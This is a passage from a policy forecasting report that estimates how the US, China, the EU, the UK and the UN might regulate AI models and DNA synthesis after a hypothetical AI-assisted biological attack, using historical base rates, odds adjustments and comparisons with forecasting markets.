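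The pandemic case would fall into a gap between the WHO, which is built for natural outbreaks, and the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which is built for cases where somebody alleges an attack. NTI and the Munich Security Conference tested this gap in February 2022 by giving 22 senior figures a scenario in which one country secretly infects another's cattle. The virus spreads to people and kills 120 million in 20 months, while the attacker uses cyber operations to hide its role. The players judged the system for assessing outbreaks of unknown origin inadequate, and NTI then proposed a UN Joint Assessment Mechanism to find the source of such outbreaks. (Players in NTI's 2025 exercise asked for something weaker, a forum to share risk assessments.) A body like the Joint Assessment Mechanism would have to exist before the attack, because a government under suspicion would have strong reason to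 oppose creating it afterwards.

### How often shocks have produced international rules

The delays below run from the first public confirmation of each event. "Binding" means that the result created legal duties for states in general.

| Shock | What states agreed | Delay | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons plant, 1979 | Voluntary exchanges of information, 1986 | 7 years | No |
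| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | Nothing new | – | – |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Security Council Resolution 1373, on terrorist finance and movement | 17 days | Yes |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Tighter Australia Group controls, 2002 | 8 months | No |
| SARS epidemic, 2003 | Rewritten international health regulations, 2005 | 832 days | Yes |
| Exposure of a nuclear smuggling network, 2004 | Security Council Resolution 1540 | 84 days | Yes |
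| Influenza pandemic, 2009 | A framework for sharing virus samples, 2011 | 2 years | No |
| West African Ebola epidemic, 2014 | Nothing new | – | – |
| Nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, 2018 | New agents added to the chemical weapons treaty's list, 2019 | 633 days | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Amended health regulations, 2024 | 1,614 days | Yes |

Binding rules followed within a year in two of the ten cases, and within three years in four. Both rules adopted within a year were Security Council resolutions about terrorists and smugglers. Of the six cases that involved disease or a biological agent, none led to a binding rule within a year, and only SARS did within three. Someone else would choose slightly different cases, but it is hard to think of a selection in which binding rules came quickly after biological events.

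### Why the 2001 talks failed and Resolution 1540 passed

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol to give the Biological Weapons Convention the inspections it lacked. By spring 2001 they had a draft of about 210 pages that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits, and submit to investigations if another member accused them. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss a state determined to cheat, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and that inspections would expose defence work and company secrets.

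On 7 December 2001, nine weeks after doctors confirmed the first case from the anthrax letters, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the negotiators working on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. The conference broke up for a year. The attack had not weakened any of the American objections, and it may have strengthened them, since officials were about to spend far more on biodefence laboratories, which inspectors would have wanted to see. Members set up a new working group in 2022 to look at verification again, but it doesn't appear to have produced a binding text. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, though there is no public sign that one exists.

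States agreed more easily on Resolution 1540. On 4 February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, confessed on television to passing on nuclear weapons technology. On 28 April the Security Council unanimously ordered every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by non-state groups, and to control the materials needed to make them. Here too the proposal predated the shock, since President Bush had asked for such a resolution in September 2003, before Khan's network became public.

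The two proposals differed mainly in who would inspect whom. The protocol would have sent foreign inspectors into American, Chinese and Russian laboratories, while Resolution 1540 told each government to police its own people and report on itself. China had a passage on intercepting shipments removed from the resolution. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favour after making clear that it would admit no inspectors. The resolution was also easier to adopt because it needed the agreement of only 15 governments, whereas the protocol needed a consensus of all the governments negotiating it, and because no Council member wanted to defend smugglers.

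This agreement was easy to reach, but its enforcement was weak. Many poorer countries still have few laws on biological materials, and a committee that reads reports can't do much about it. After an attack, states will therefore probably agree fastest on rules that each of them applies at home, against people whom no government will defend. Synthesis screening fits that description, as would a ban on terrorists' use of AI to make weapons, though the ban would change little because every government already punishes terrorists. Inspecting AI companies' models, or the data centres that train them, looks much more like the 2001 protocol, so agreement on it would probably be harder.

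### Talks between the United States and China up to December 2026

Any agreement that covered open-weight models would need both the Chinese and American governments. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. In the official statements, the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", a term President Trump prefers, while Beijing calls it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders signed no formal AI agreement. They think the value of the dialogue lies in a habit of talking before a crisis.

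Two months later, the channel was still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither side had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for passing reports on. The United States has such reporting rules only at state level. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said the incidents could include deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents. That would include an AI-assisted biological attack, but nobody in either government appears to have said that the channel covers one.

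Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary and lead American negotiator, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance's summary of a television interview, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent also told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but none of the written statements after the meeting included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

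Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a second round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. No public account of it seems to have followed, though the talks may have taken place quietly. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relying on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

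### The case for convergence

One forecast is that an attack would frighten governments into agreeing on a few narrow measures that they can check. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, makes the best case for starting with the screening of DNA synthesis orders, and proposes adding it to the agenda of the US–China talks. It distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. Contingent cooperation works only if both sides act together, as in arms control, where a country that keeps its promise while its rival cheats ends up weaker. In demonstrated cooperation, each side does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other the evidence. Screening is the second kind, because the United States loses nothing militarily by screening DNA orders even if China doesn't.

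Screening also costs companies little. ChinaTalk points out that ordering DNA takes days, whereas developing a drug takes years, so a slightly slower order barely matters. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation that has worked with Chinese companies and experts, already offers free screening software.

Outsiders can also check screening fairly easily, unlike a promise not to train a certain kind of model. If states agreed, an international group could place test orders like those in the Cotton–Klobuchar bill without entering a laboratory or seeing company secrets. Test orders would work only on suppliers that sell to strangers, which excludes state laboratories, but an amateur attacker couldn't buy from those laboratories either.

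Other signs of convergence are weaker. On 3 December Interpol's members overwhelmingly adopted a resolution against the misuse of AI in crime and terrorism (The Standard, *Night Recap*, 2026). Interpol resolutions don't oblige governments to pass laws, and opposing AI-assisted terrorism is uncontroversial among governments. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin (2026), proposes that the next US–China talks take up a more demanding topic, what developers must do before they release a system. Pre-release requirements would suit open-weight models, but each government would have to trust the other's account of tests it could not watch.

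As of early December, neither government had publicly put DNA screening on the agenda. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. He was describing the relationship as it stands, and the optimists argue that an attack would change it.

### The case for conflict

The opposite forecast is that states would blame each other, impose sanctions, ban foreign models and compete harder to develop AI. A strong recent precedent is the dispute between Australia and China over COVID-19. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origin of the virus. In May China put tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, officially because of unfair pricing, and later restricted imports of Australian wine and other goods. The barley tariffs lasted more than three years. Governments will remember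 this when they decide whether to call for an inquiry into an engineered pandemic.

American politics would push the same way. In CSIS's *Rep. Adam Smith on Engaging China*, a speaker said that many members of Congress, and much of the public, still want to blame China for COVID. In June 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to the South China Morning Post's *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Bessent had said two days earlier that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead. An attack would give officials who already see China as the enemy an event to blame on it.

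The United States could easily impose sanctions. A 1991 law requires the president to sanction any foreign government found to have used biological or chemical weapons, and the United States applied it to Russia five months after the Salisbury poisoning. The law would not cover a Chinese company whose published model had helped an attacker with no ties to the company, but the Treasury could sanction it under its general powers.

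Fear of a rival also weakens rules at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri thinks this belief is mistaken, partly because leads do not last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that deregulation would spread the means to make biological weapons, an argument that would be far more persuasive after an attack. But someone who believed China was responsible could accept that argument and still conclude that American laboratories should go faster, to build defences first.

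The military part of this forecast is harder to assess. A government that suspected a state attack would expand its biodefence research, which is hard to distinguish from weapons work from abroad. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese militaries were still meeting in November 2026 to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters at sea, although a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly. Those meetings deal with ships and aircraft, so they would do little to settle a dispute about a virus.

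The Salisbury poisoning suggests that forecasts should allow for both conflict and agreement between states after an attack. Within a month, more than 20 countries had expelled Russian diplomats. In November 2019, 20 months after the poisoning, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including Russia, agreed by consensus to a narrow technical change, which added the family of nerve agents used in the attack to the treaty's list. However, that treaty had a permanent organisation to carry the proposal through, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent.

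### The pandemic case under each forecast

Suppose millions are dead, scientists agree that someone engineered the virus, and after several months investigators find a Chinese open-weight model on a suspect's computer.

If the United States and China converge, they handle blame for the attack separately from preventing another. American officials pass the evidence to Beijing privately, perhaps through the incident channel, before publishing it. Each country makes screening compulsory for its own reasons. Chinese developers quietly stop publishing their strongest models, and Washington does not claim credit. By the second year the two sides might exchange lists of dangerous sequences or accept each other's approved suppliers. None of this requires them to agree on where the virus came from, which could be difficult. The joint study by the WHO and China in early 2021 did not settle the origin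 of COVID-19, and in 2025 a WHO expert group said China had still not shared the data it needed.

If conflict prevails, the evidence leaks or a politician announces it. Beijing calls it a fabrication and asks what American biodefence laboratories were doing. Many Americans conclude that the virus was Chinese because the model was, though that does not follow. Washington sanctions the developer, bars American firms from hosting its models, and presses allies to do the same. China has a particular reason to resist, because accepting the finding would discredit Xi Jinping's offer of open-source AI to other countries. He has made open-source AI part of his diplomacy and has proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

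China could also retaliate by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. It controls much of the supply. On 24 November it extended its pause on restricting those exports, while a Commerce Ministry researcher said that China still had many options (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). The trade truce rests largely on the two presidents' rapport, so it would probably not survive an accusation of mass killing.

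In the pandemic case, conflict is more likely than agreement during the first year. The incident channel would be least useful in this case, since no company has records of what the attacker did and neither side would trust the other's forensic work. Later, the two governments would be rather likely to adopt similar screening rules separately, each for its own protection. Observers might call this cooperation even if the two governments were barely in contact.

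In the contained case, states would have much less to disagree about because none would be under suspicion. The United States could take a draft resolution to the Security Council within weeks, as it did after 11 September. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" of AI, which he repeated in Shenzhen, would probably limit the draft to terrorists and materials and leave AI companies out.

### How one country's rules could spread without a treaty

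A government that controls access to a large market can often set rules for companies abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the EU's influence on worldwide product standards. The government makes compliance a condition of sale, and exporters comply to keep their customers. If running two systems costs more than running one, they apply the strict rule everywhere. They then ask their home governments to impose it on local rivals that have avoided the expense.

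An American rule on DNA screening might extend only partly to orders from other countries. A supplier that has bought the software and trained its staff might as well screen everybody. But checking customers costs money on each order, so a firm could do it thoroughly for American buyers and carelessly for the rest. The United States could close that gap by requiring any supplier that sells to Americans to screen all its orders, wherever they are going. The White House policy of November 2026 doesn't require this.

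Political restrictions can also remove the incentive to meet American standards, because a company that will lose its American customers whatever it does has no commercial reason to comply. A law of December 2025 keeps federal money away from certain Chinese biotechnology firms, and the DNA supplier BGI was on a Pentagon list that the law relies on. After an attack, Congress would be tempted to bar Chinese suppliers altogether. The United States could then no longer use market access to influence suppliers in China, the country that has the most of them.

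After an attack, the US Commerce Department could create an international rule on cloud services without a negotiation, by making customer checks a condition of its export licences for advanced AI chips. On 16 November it announced that shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, with an exemption for companies based in the United States (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). The aim was to stop Chinese firms from renting the chips abroad. China threatened countermeasures the next day, and would presumably respond the same way to new conditions, whatever their stated purpose.

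Banking offers a model that invites less retaliation. The Financial Action Task Force, a body of governments that the G7 set up in 1989, issues non-binding recommendations against money laundering. It also lists countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with suspicion. Seven weeks after the 11 September attacks, it added recommendations on terrorist finance. A similar group could list countries whose DNA suppliers fail test orders, and journals, funders and customs officers could act on the list. Bessent described a broader approach in May, when he said the United States would put its own best practices on AI in place and "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

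None of these routes would work on a developer that sells nothing abroad and gives its model away, because it has no foreign market to lose.

### Estimates for international measures

These judgements start from the base rates above and adjust for the scale of the attack and for a Security Council more divided than in 2001 or 2004. Each cell gives the chance within one year, then within three.

| Measure | No attack | Contained case | Pandemic case |
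|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution creating new binding duties on biological weapons or materials | 1% / 3% | 25% / 35% | 4% / 15% |
| Joint public commitment by the United States and China to synthesis screening | 4% / 12% | 10% / 22% | 6% / 22% |
| New international body with standing authority to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin | 1% / 4% | 2% / 8% | 5% / 20% |
| Binding inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention | Under 1% / 1% | Under 1% / 2% | Under 1% / 3% |
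| American sanctions on a Chinese AI developer or the Chinese government, citing the attack | – | 1% / 2% | 20% / 45% |

A Security Council resolution is more likely in the contained case, even though far fewer people die, because no permanent member would have a reason to veto it. In the pandemic case, China could veto any text that implied its guilt, and the United States could veto any text that left this out. The investigating body is more likely in the pandemic case, because it would be meant for disputed pandemics and most governments outside the dispute would want one. They could set it up through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, but it would still need permission to enter the country where the outbreak began.

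## Putting probabilities on each response

The estimates so far for each measure start from what governments did after earlier shocks and are then adjusted up or down by judgement. Setting out these steps lets a sceptic dispute one input instead of the final estimate.

### From a base rate to an estimate

Governments imposed new binding controls on dangerous agents or research within a year of about 25% of the comparable past events. Most of those events killed far fewer people than the contained case would, which is a reason to start higher. But most of the controls fell on laboratories, and AI companies can fight regulation much harder than laboratories can. These differences roughly cancel, so 25% is a fair starting point.

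The forecaster then adjusts the starting probability of each response by asking whether an official already has the legal power to impose it, whether somebody has drafted the text, whether it fits what people think went wrong, and who would oppose it.

These adjustments are easiest to make in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. The forecaster multiplies the odds by a number above 1 for each factor that makes the response more likely and by a number below 1 for each factor that makes it less likely, then converts the result back to a probability. The examples below assume the contained case and a one-year window.

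| Measure | Legal power | Drafted text | Fit | Opposition | Final odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-screening law, if the attacker ordered DNA | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 | ×1.4 | 1.87 | 65% |
| Ban on American firms offering a Chinese open-weight model, if the attacker used one | ×2 | ×1 | ×1.25 | ×1 | 0.83 | 45% |
| Law creating an emergency power to suspend models | ×1 | ×2 | ×1.6 | ×0.5 | 0.53 | 35% |
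| Licensing law | ×1 | ×0.7 | ×1 | ×0.15 | 0.035 | 3% |

The laws get a neutral ×1 for legal power because Congress can create whatever power it lacks. The multipliers are judgements, since eight past cases are far too few to measure them. They also overlap. A finished draft often exists because few people objected to it, so counting both the draft and the weak opposition in full would count one advantage twice. The screening law therefore gets only ×1.4 for its weak opposition.

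A drafted text does little without a shock. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. The doubling for a finished text therefore applies only after an attack.

### A limit on open-weight releases, step by step

Some measures depend on a chain of events, and it is better to estimate the probability of each event. For example, if the pandemic case occurs, will the United States adopt, within a year of the first official confirmation, a binding rule or law that restricts publication of AI models above some capability threshold? Four inputs are enough to estimate the probability.

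- A is the chance that the US government and most of the American public accept within the year that AI helped. Investigators would need months, and the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, so 45% seems reasonable.
- B is the chance that, if they accept it, they blame the publication of the model and not mainly a DNA supplier, a laboratory or the Chinese state. Here it is 80%.
- C is the chance that the government restricts publication within the year, given both of those. With only a few months left, a threshold to define and lawsuits certain, it is 9%.
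- D is the chance that the government restricts publication anyway, if A or B fails. The no-attack estimate of 1% will do.

> A × B × C + (1 − A × B) × D
> = 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.09 + (1 − 0.36) × 0.01
> = 0.0324 + 0.0064
> = 0.0388, or about 4%

To find out which input matters most, change one at a time and leave the others alone.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
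| A: AI's role accepted | 20% | 2.3% | 70% | 5.5% |
| B: open publication blamed | 50% | 2.8% | 95% | 4.4% |
| C: government restricts publication | 3% | 1.7% | 30% | 11.4% |
| D: other routes | 0.5% | 3.6% | 4% | 5.8% |

C moves the result most, by nearly ten percentage points, partly because its range is wide. In a product, doubling any one input doubles the result, so the input that people know least about has the largest effect. B is already at 80%, so it can't double. For this question, a forecaster therefore learns more from studying how Congress and the courts would treat a publication limit than from studying how fast investigators work.

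The estimate is 21% if every input is at its high value and 0.8% if every input is at its low value. Neither extreme is likely, because the inputs would all have to be wrong in the same direction.

The same calculation applies to a contained attack that used a Chinese open-weight model. Investigators would have the facts early, so A and B both rise to 90%, and C rises to 12% because most of the year remains, giving a result of 9.9%. With a closed American model, hardly anyone would blame open publication, and nearly all of the 4% estimate comes from the last term. Congress might write a law about the closed model and extend it to open ones.

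Forecasters get chains like this wrong when they leave out D, as if the government could act only by the expected route, or when they estimate C as though nothing had happened yet. The estimate of C has to assume a Congress that already believes a published model helped to kill millions of people, which is hard to imagine in an ordinary year.

### Checking the numbers against each other

Forecasts often give inconsistent probabilities to related events. In *When will a national law be in force in the US*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, traders bet on when a law would impose safety requirements on AI models. They gave 69% for a date before 2029 and 66% for a date before 2030, but the second figure can't be lower, because anything that happens before 2029 also happens before 2030. They also gave 71% for "before 2031" and 34% for "after 2030 or never", which should add up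 to 100% but add up to 105%. Only four people had traded, so the errors had not been corrected.

The same rules apply to the estimates here. The probability of a measure can't fall as the time window lengthens. An order that cuts off all Americans can't be more likely than an order that restricts anyone. The chance of getting at least one of several measures can't be lower than the highest individual chance or higher than the sum of them all. In the contained case, the one-year figures are 35% for an emergency power, 25% for a testing law and 3% for licensing, so the chance of at least one is between 35% and 63%. It is probably near the bottom of that range, perhaps 42%, because legislators would put several measures in the same bill.

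One earlier estimate needs this kind of check. The chance of a federal order restricting access to some closed model, without any attack, was 5% in a given 30 days. Over twelve such periods that becomes 46% (1 − 0.95¹²), which sounds high for something that had happened once by December 2026. The answer is a bit lower if the monthly rate is uncertain. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the yearly chance is 40%. That is still high, so an attack would change this forecast less over a year than over a month.

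### Estimates for every measure

Every figure in the table is the author's judgement and assumes an attack in early 2027. Each case shows the chance within 30 days, one year and three years. The range gives the lowest and highest one-year figures that a careful forecaster with the same evidence could defend. A measure counts once a government adopts it, even if a court or a later government undoes it.

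| Measure | Contained case | Range, 1 year | Pandemic case | Range, 1 year | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order restricts access to some closed model | 30 / 60 / 75% | 40–80% | 5 / 40 / 65% | 20–65% | Officials did it within a day in June 2026 |
| US order cuts off all American users of a closed model | 10 / 15 / 25% | 5–35% | 1 / 3 / 8% | 1–8% | Firms would withdraw first, and the legal power is weak |
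| US law: emergency power to suspend models | 2 / 35 / 60% | 20–55% | <1 / 12 / 45% | 5–30% | Both parties and one developer have drafts |
| US law: testing before release | 1 / 25 / 50% | 12–45% | <1 / 10 / 40% | 4–25% | It needs technical standards first |
| US law: licensing | <1 / 3 / 12% | 1–10% | <1 / 1 / 10% | <1–5% | The president and the industry oppose it |
| US order speeds up or widens the DNA-screening policy | 30 / 50 / 55% | 30–70% | 20 / 40 / 45% | 20–60% | It needs no new law |
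| US law: DNA screening by all suppliers | 3 / 45 / 68% | 25–65% | 1 / 35 / 75% | 20–55% | A text exists and large suppliers want it |
| US bars firms from offering a Chinese open-weight model | 1 / 12 / 27% | 5–25% | 1 / 25 / 50% | 10–45% | The power exists and the target is foreign |
| US restricts publication of powerful models | <1 / 4 / 14% | 1–10% | <1 / 4 / 20% | 1–12% | It would face a free-speech lawsuit |
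| US customer checks for cloud services | 1 / 20 / 40% | 10–35% | <1 / 12 / 40% | 5–25% | An old proposal is ready to revive |
| US reporting of large training runs | 4 / 30 / 50% | 15–50% | 1 / 12 / 40% | 5–25% | A president can restore it by order |
| US sanctions on a Chinese AI developer or China's government | <1 / 1 / 2% | <1–4% | 2 / 20 / 45% | 8–40% | It depends on who gets the blame |
| EU formally restricts or recalls a model | <1 / 6 / 15% | 2–15% | <1 / 10 / 30% | 4–25% | Developers would settle first |
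| EU customer checks for synthetic DNA | 1 / 50 / 92% | 30–65% | 1 / 40 / 90% | 20–60% | The bill is already moving |
| UK law: DNA screening | 2 / 45 / 75% | 25–65% | 2 / 40 / 80% | 20–60% | Parliament can move fast |
| UK law: power to stop an AI model | 1 / 30 / 60% | 12–50% | <1 / 20 / 55% | 8–40% | A committee has listed the powers |
| China: published rule on DNA screening | 1 / 15 / 40% | 5–30% | 2 / 25 / 60% | 10–45% | Ministries can use the Biosecurity Law |
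| China: published limit on open-weight models | <1 / 10 / 28% | 3–25% | <1 / 15 / 40% | 5–35% | A private instruction is easier |
| Binding Security Council resolution | 8 / 25 / 35% | 10–45% | <1 / 4 / 15% | 1–10% | A veto is unlikely only if no state is accused |
| US–China commitment to DNA screening | 1 / 10 / 22% | 3–25% | <1 / 6 / 22% | 2–15% | Each side could act alone |
| New international body to investigate outbreaks | <1 / 2 / 8% | <1–5% | <1 / 5 / 20% | 1–12% | Accused governments would resist it |

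A law making it a crime to possess a listed AI model also stays below 5% in every window in both cases, as do binding inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

The 30-day probabilities are nearly all very low, except those for orders under existing powers. With no other information, a forecaster should expect that in the first month a company will act and a government will make speeches and perhaps issue one executive order.

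### What forecasting platforms have published

No public forecasting platform appears to have a question on what governments would do after an AI-assisted biological attack. The 2025 expert study by Williams and colleagues estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk of an epidemic, but not how likely anybody would be to adopt them. Forecasting platforms do have many questions on AI legislation in ordinary times, which help check the no-attack baselines.

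The most clearly defined of these is the RAND question on a law that "substantively regulates" AI, which closed at the end of 2025. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* required the law to name AI explicitly and create binding requirements, and excluded executive orders and new agency rules. The final crowd forecast was 1%, and Congress passed no such law.

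A broader Metaculus question for 2026, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, also counted executive orders. In July, 820 forecasters put the chance at 21%. The site lists a "watered down" executive order as one influence that lowered the estimate. Betting markets gave similar figures. Orrery, a site that tracks prices, showed about 28% in April on a contract covering laws that would forbid certain models or limit training, and Octagon AI reported 26% in June for AI regulation becoming law by 1 January 2027. At the start of December, Congress still hadn't passed a law on the safety of advanced models.

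These contracts don't all define "regulation" the same way. Under the terms in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a ban on exporting AI software to a particular country would count if it applied to language models. A trader could therefore win because of an export ban that did nothing about safety.

Metaculus forecasters give mandatory safety checks on AI models a probability close to the estimate used here. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) lists a related question, on whether a federal law, regulation or executive order would require such checks before 20 January 2029. The forecast was 25% in late 2025, down from 35% that summer. The estimate here is also 25% for a testing law within three years if there is no attack, although it covers only statutes and a slightly later period.

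In September 2025, forecasters gave a 72% chance that a new American law would regulate powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed AI before 2028, according to the list of related questions in Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium provision* (2025). This report's estimate for a limit on publishing open-weight models within three years, assuming no attack, is only 4%. Some of the gap comes from the different wording, since a law could be tighter on open models without limiting their publication.

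But the crowd's 72% also looks unreliable. Metaculus' *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly than closed-source* was at 25% in October 2024, when ten people had answered, and no federal law in between explains the 47-point jump. The September 2025 page also gave only 35% for safety checks of any kind by a later date, which is hard to reconcile with 72%. Since then, the government has left open models out of its tests. Someone who still trusts the crowd should raise the open-weight estimates a lot.

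Licensing forecasts vary even more. An October 2024 copy of Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) shows a 10% chance of a licence requirement before 2026, based on 43 forecasters. Neither government imposed one. In February 2026, a list of markets on the Manifold page *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* showed a 49% chance of a federal licence requirement for frontier models by 2028. Manifold traders don't risk real money, and a market with few traders can stay at an implausible price for months. *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, also on Manifold, showed a 13% chance in October 2025 of limits on AI models above a certain size by January 2027, which is more plausible.

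### Common errors

Forecasters often treat announcements as if they were rules already in force. Governments would respond to an attack with summits, pledges and bills within days, and a forecaster reading the news would feel certain that regulation was coming. The AI Kill Switch Act took two days to introduce but was still in committee four months later. Broadband Breakfast reports that its sponsor, Ted Lieu, told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass it before the session ended.

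Another error is to assume that governments will choose the measure that best fits the attack. In the odds table, a good fit at most doubles a measure's odds, while opposition cuts the odds of licensing by a factor of more than six. If an attacker used an open-weight model and never ordered DNA, a screening law would fit the attack badly but would still be more likely than a limit on publishing such models.

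The third error is to forget that rules can be repealed. President Biden's reporting duties for large training runs, his export rule for closed models, his DNA-screening framework and his policy on risky research were all executive measures, and President Trump's administration rescinded, abandoned or replaced all four. Congress, by contrast, has kept or strengthened the pathogen laws of 1996 to 2002. It is hard to forecast whether a rule will survive. A copy of a Metaculus forecast from November 2025, ten months after Trump rescinded the reporting duties, shows that 106 forecasters still gave a 15% chance that such duties would be in place at the end of the year.

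The chance that a rule is in force at a later date is the chance that it is adopted times the chance that it isn't repealed before then. Suppose that, in the contained case, there is a 30% chance that a president orders reporting of training runs within a year of an attack in early 2027, and a 60% chance that the next president keeps the order. The chance that the order is adopted and still in force in early 2030 is then 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%. Repeal doesn't always mean weaker rules, since the replacement for Biden's screening framework was stricter than the original.

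### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The RAND crowd's 1% forecast for an AI law before 2026 scores (0.01 − 0)², or 0.0001.

A forecaster's score is more informative when compared with another forecaster's. Suppose the contained case occurs and after a year Congress has passed a DNA-screening law but neither an emergency power nor licensing. One forecaster used the probabilities in the table above, while another gave every response the 25% base rate.

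| Measure | Outcome | Table's forecast | Score | Base-rate forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-screening law | 1 | 45% | 0.3025 | 25% | 0.5625 |
| Emergency power | 0 | 35% | 0.1225 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Licensing | 0 | 3% | 0.0009 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | | 0.142 | | 0.229 |

The first forecaster scored better, so the adjustments helped. Had Congress passed nothing, the averages would have been 0.109 and 0.063, and the plain base rate would have scored better. One attack can't show which forecaster is better, because the same political mood would drive all three outcomes.

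The Brier score also barely separates small probabilities. If the United States adopts no limit on publication, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 4% scores 0.0016, though the second probability is four times the first. The logarithmic score, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, penalizes misplaced confidence more. If the country adopted a limit, the forecaster who said 1% would lose 4.6 points and the one who said 4% would lose 3.2.

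There will most likely be no such attack, so forecasters won't be able to score their conditional forecasts, but they can still score their no-attack baselines. Someone who gives 15% for a screening law by early 2028 will find out whether Congress passed one, and a forecaster with bad baselines probably has bad conditional estimates too. Forecasters can also practice on smaller shocks, such as the Hugging Face break-in, for which the one-year window after OpenAI's disclosure closes on 21 July 2027.

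### Signs to watch

In 2023 Raj Panjabi, then a White House biosecurity official, learned that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. His team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would show a pandemic was starting. They found no sign of it, and he advised against mobilizing the government. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Panjabi proposes similar triggers for AI, each paired with an action. For example, proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous biological work would trigger wider screening of DNA orders.

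Forecasters also need to decide in advance how far each sign should move a probability, so that they don't overreact to a dramatic week. The sizes of the shifts below are judgements too.

| Sign | Estimate it should move | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors merge the Senate and House screening bills and reintroduce them early in 2027 | US screening law, contained case, one year | 45% to 52% |
| Congress leaves NIST without money to test screening software | The same | 45% to 38% |
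| The FRONTIER Act or the kill-switch bill passes either chamber with votes from both parties | Emergency power, contained case, one year | 35% to 48% |
| The year-end defence bill bans Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips | Cloud customer checks, contained case, one year | 20% to 28% |
| Congress bars Chinese open-weight models from government devices | Ban on firms offering such a model, pandemic case, one year | 25% to 30% |
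| The Commerce Department defines which models need tests before publication | Publication limit, pandemic case, one year | 4% to 7% |
| An appeals court rules that model parameters are protected speech | The same | 4% to 2% |
| A laboratory trial finds that 2026 models help novices substantially | Testing law without an attack, three years | 25% to 33% |

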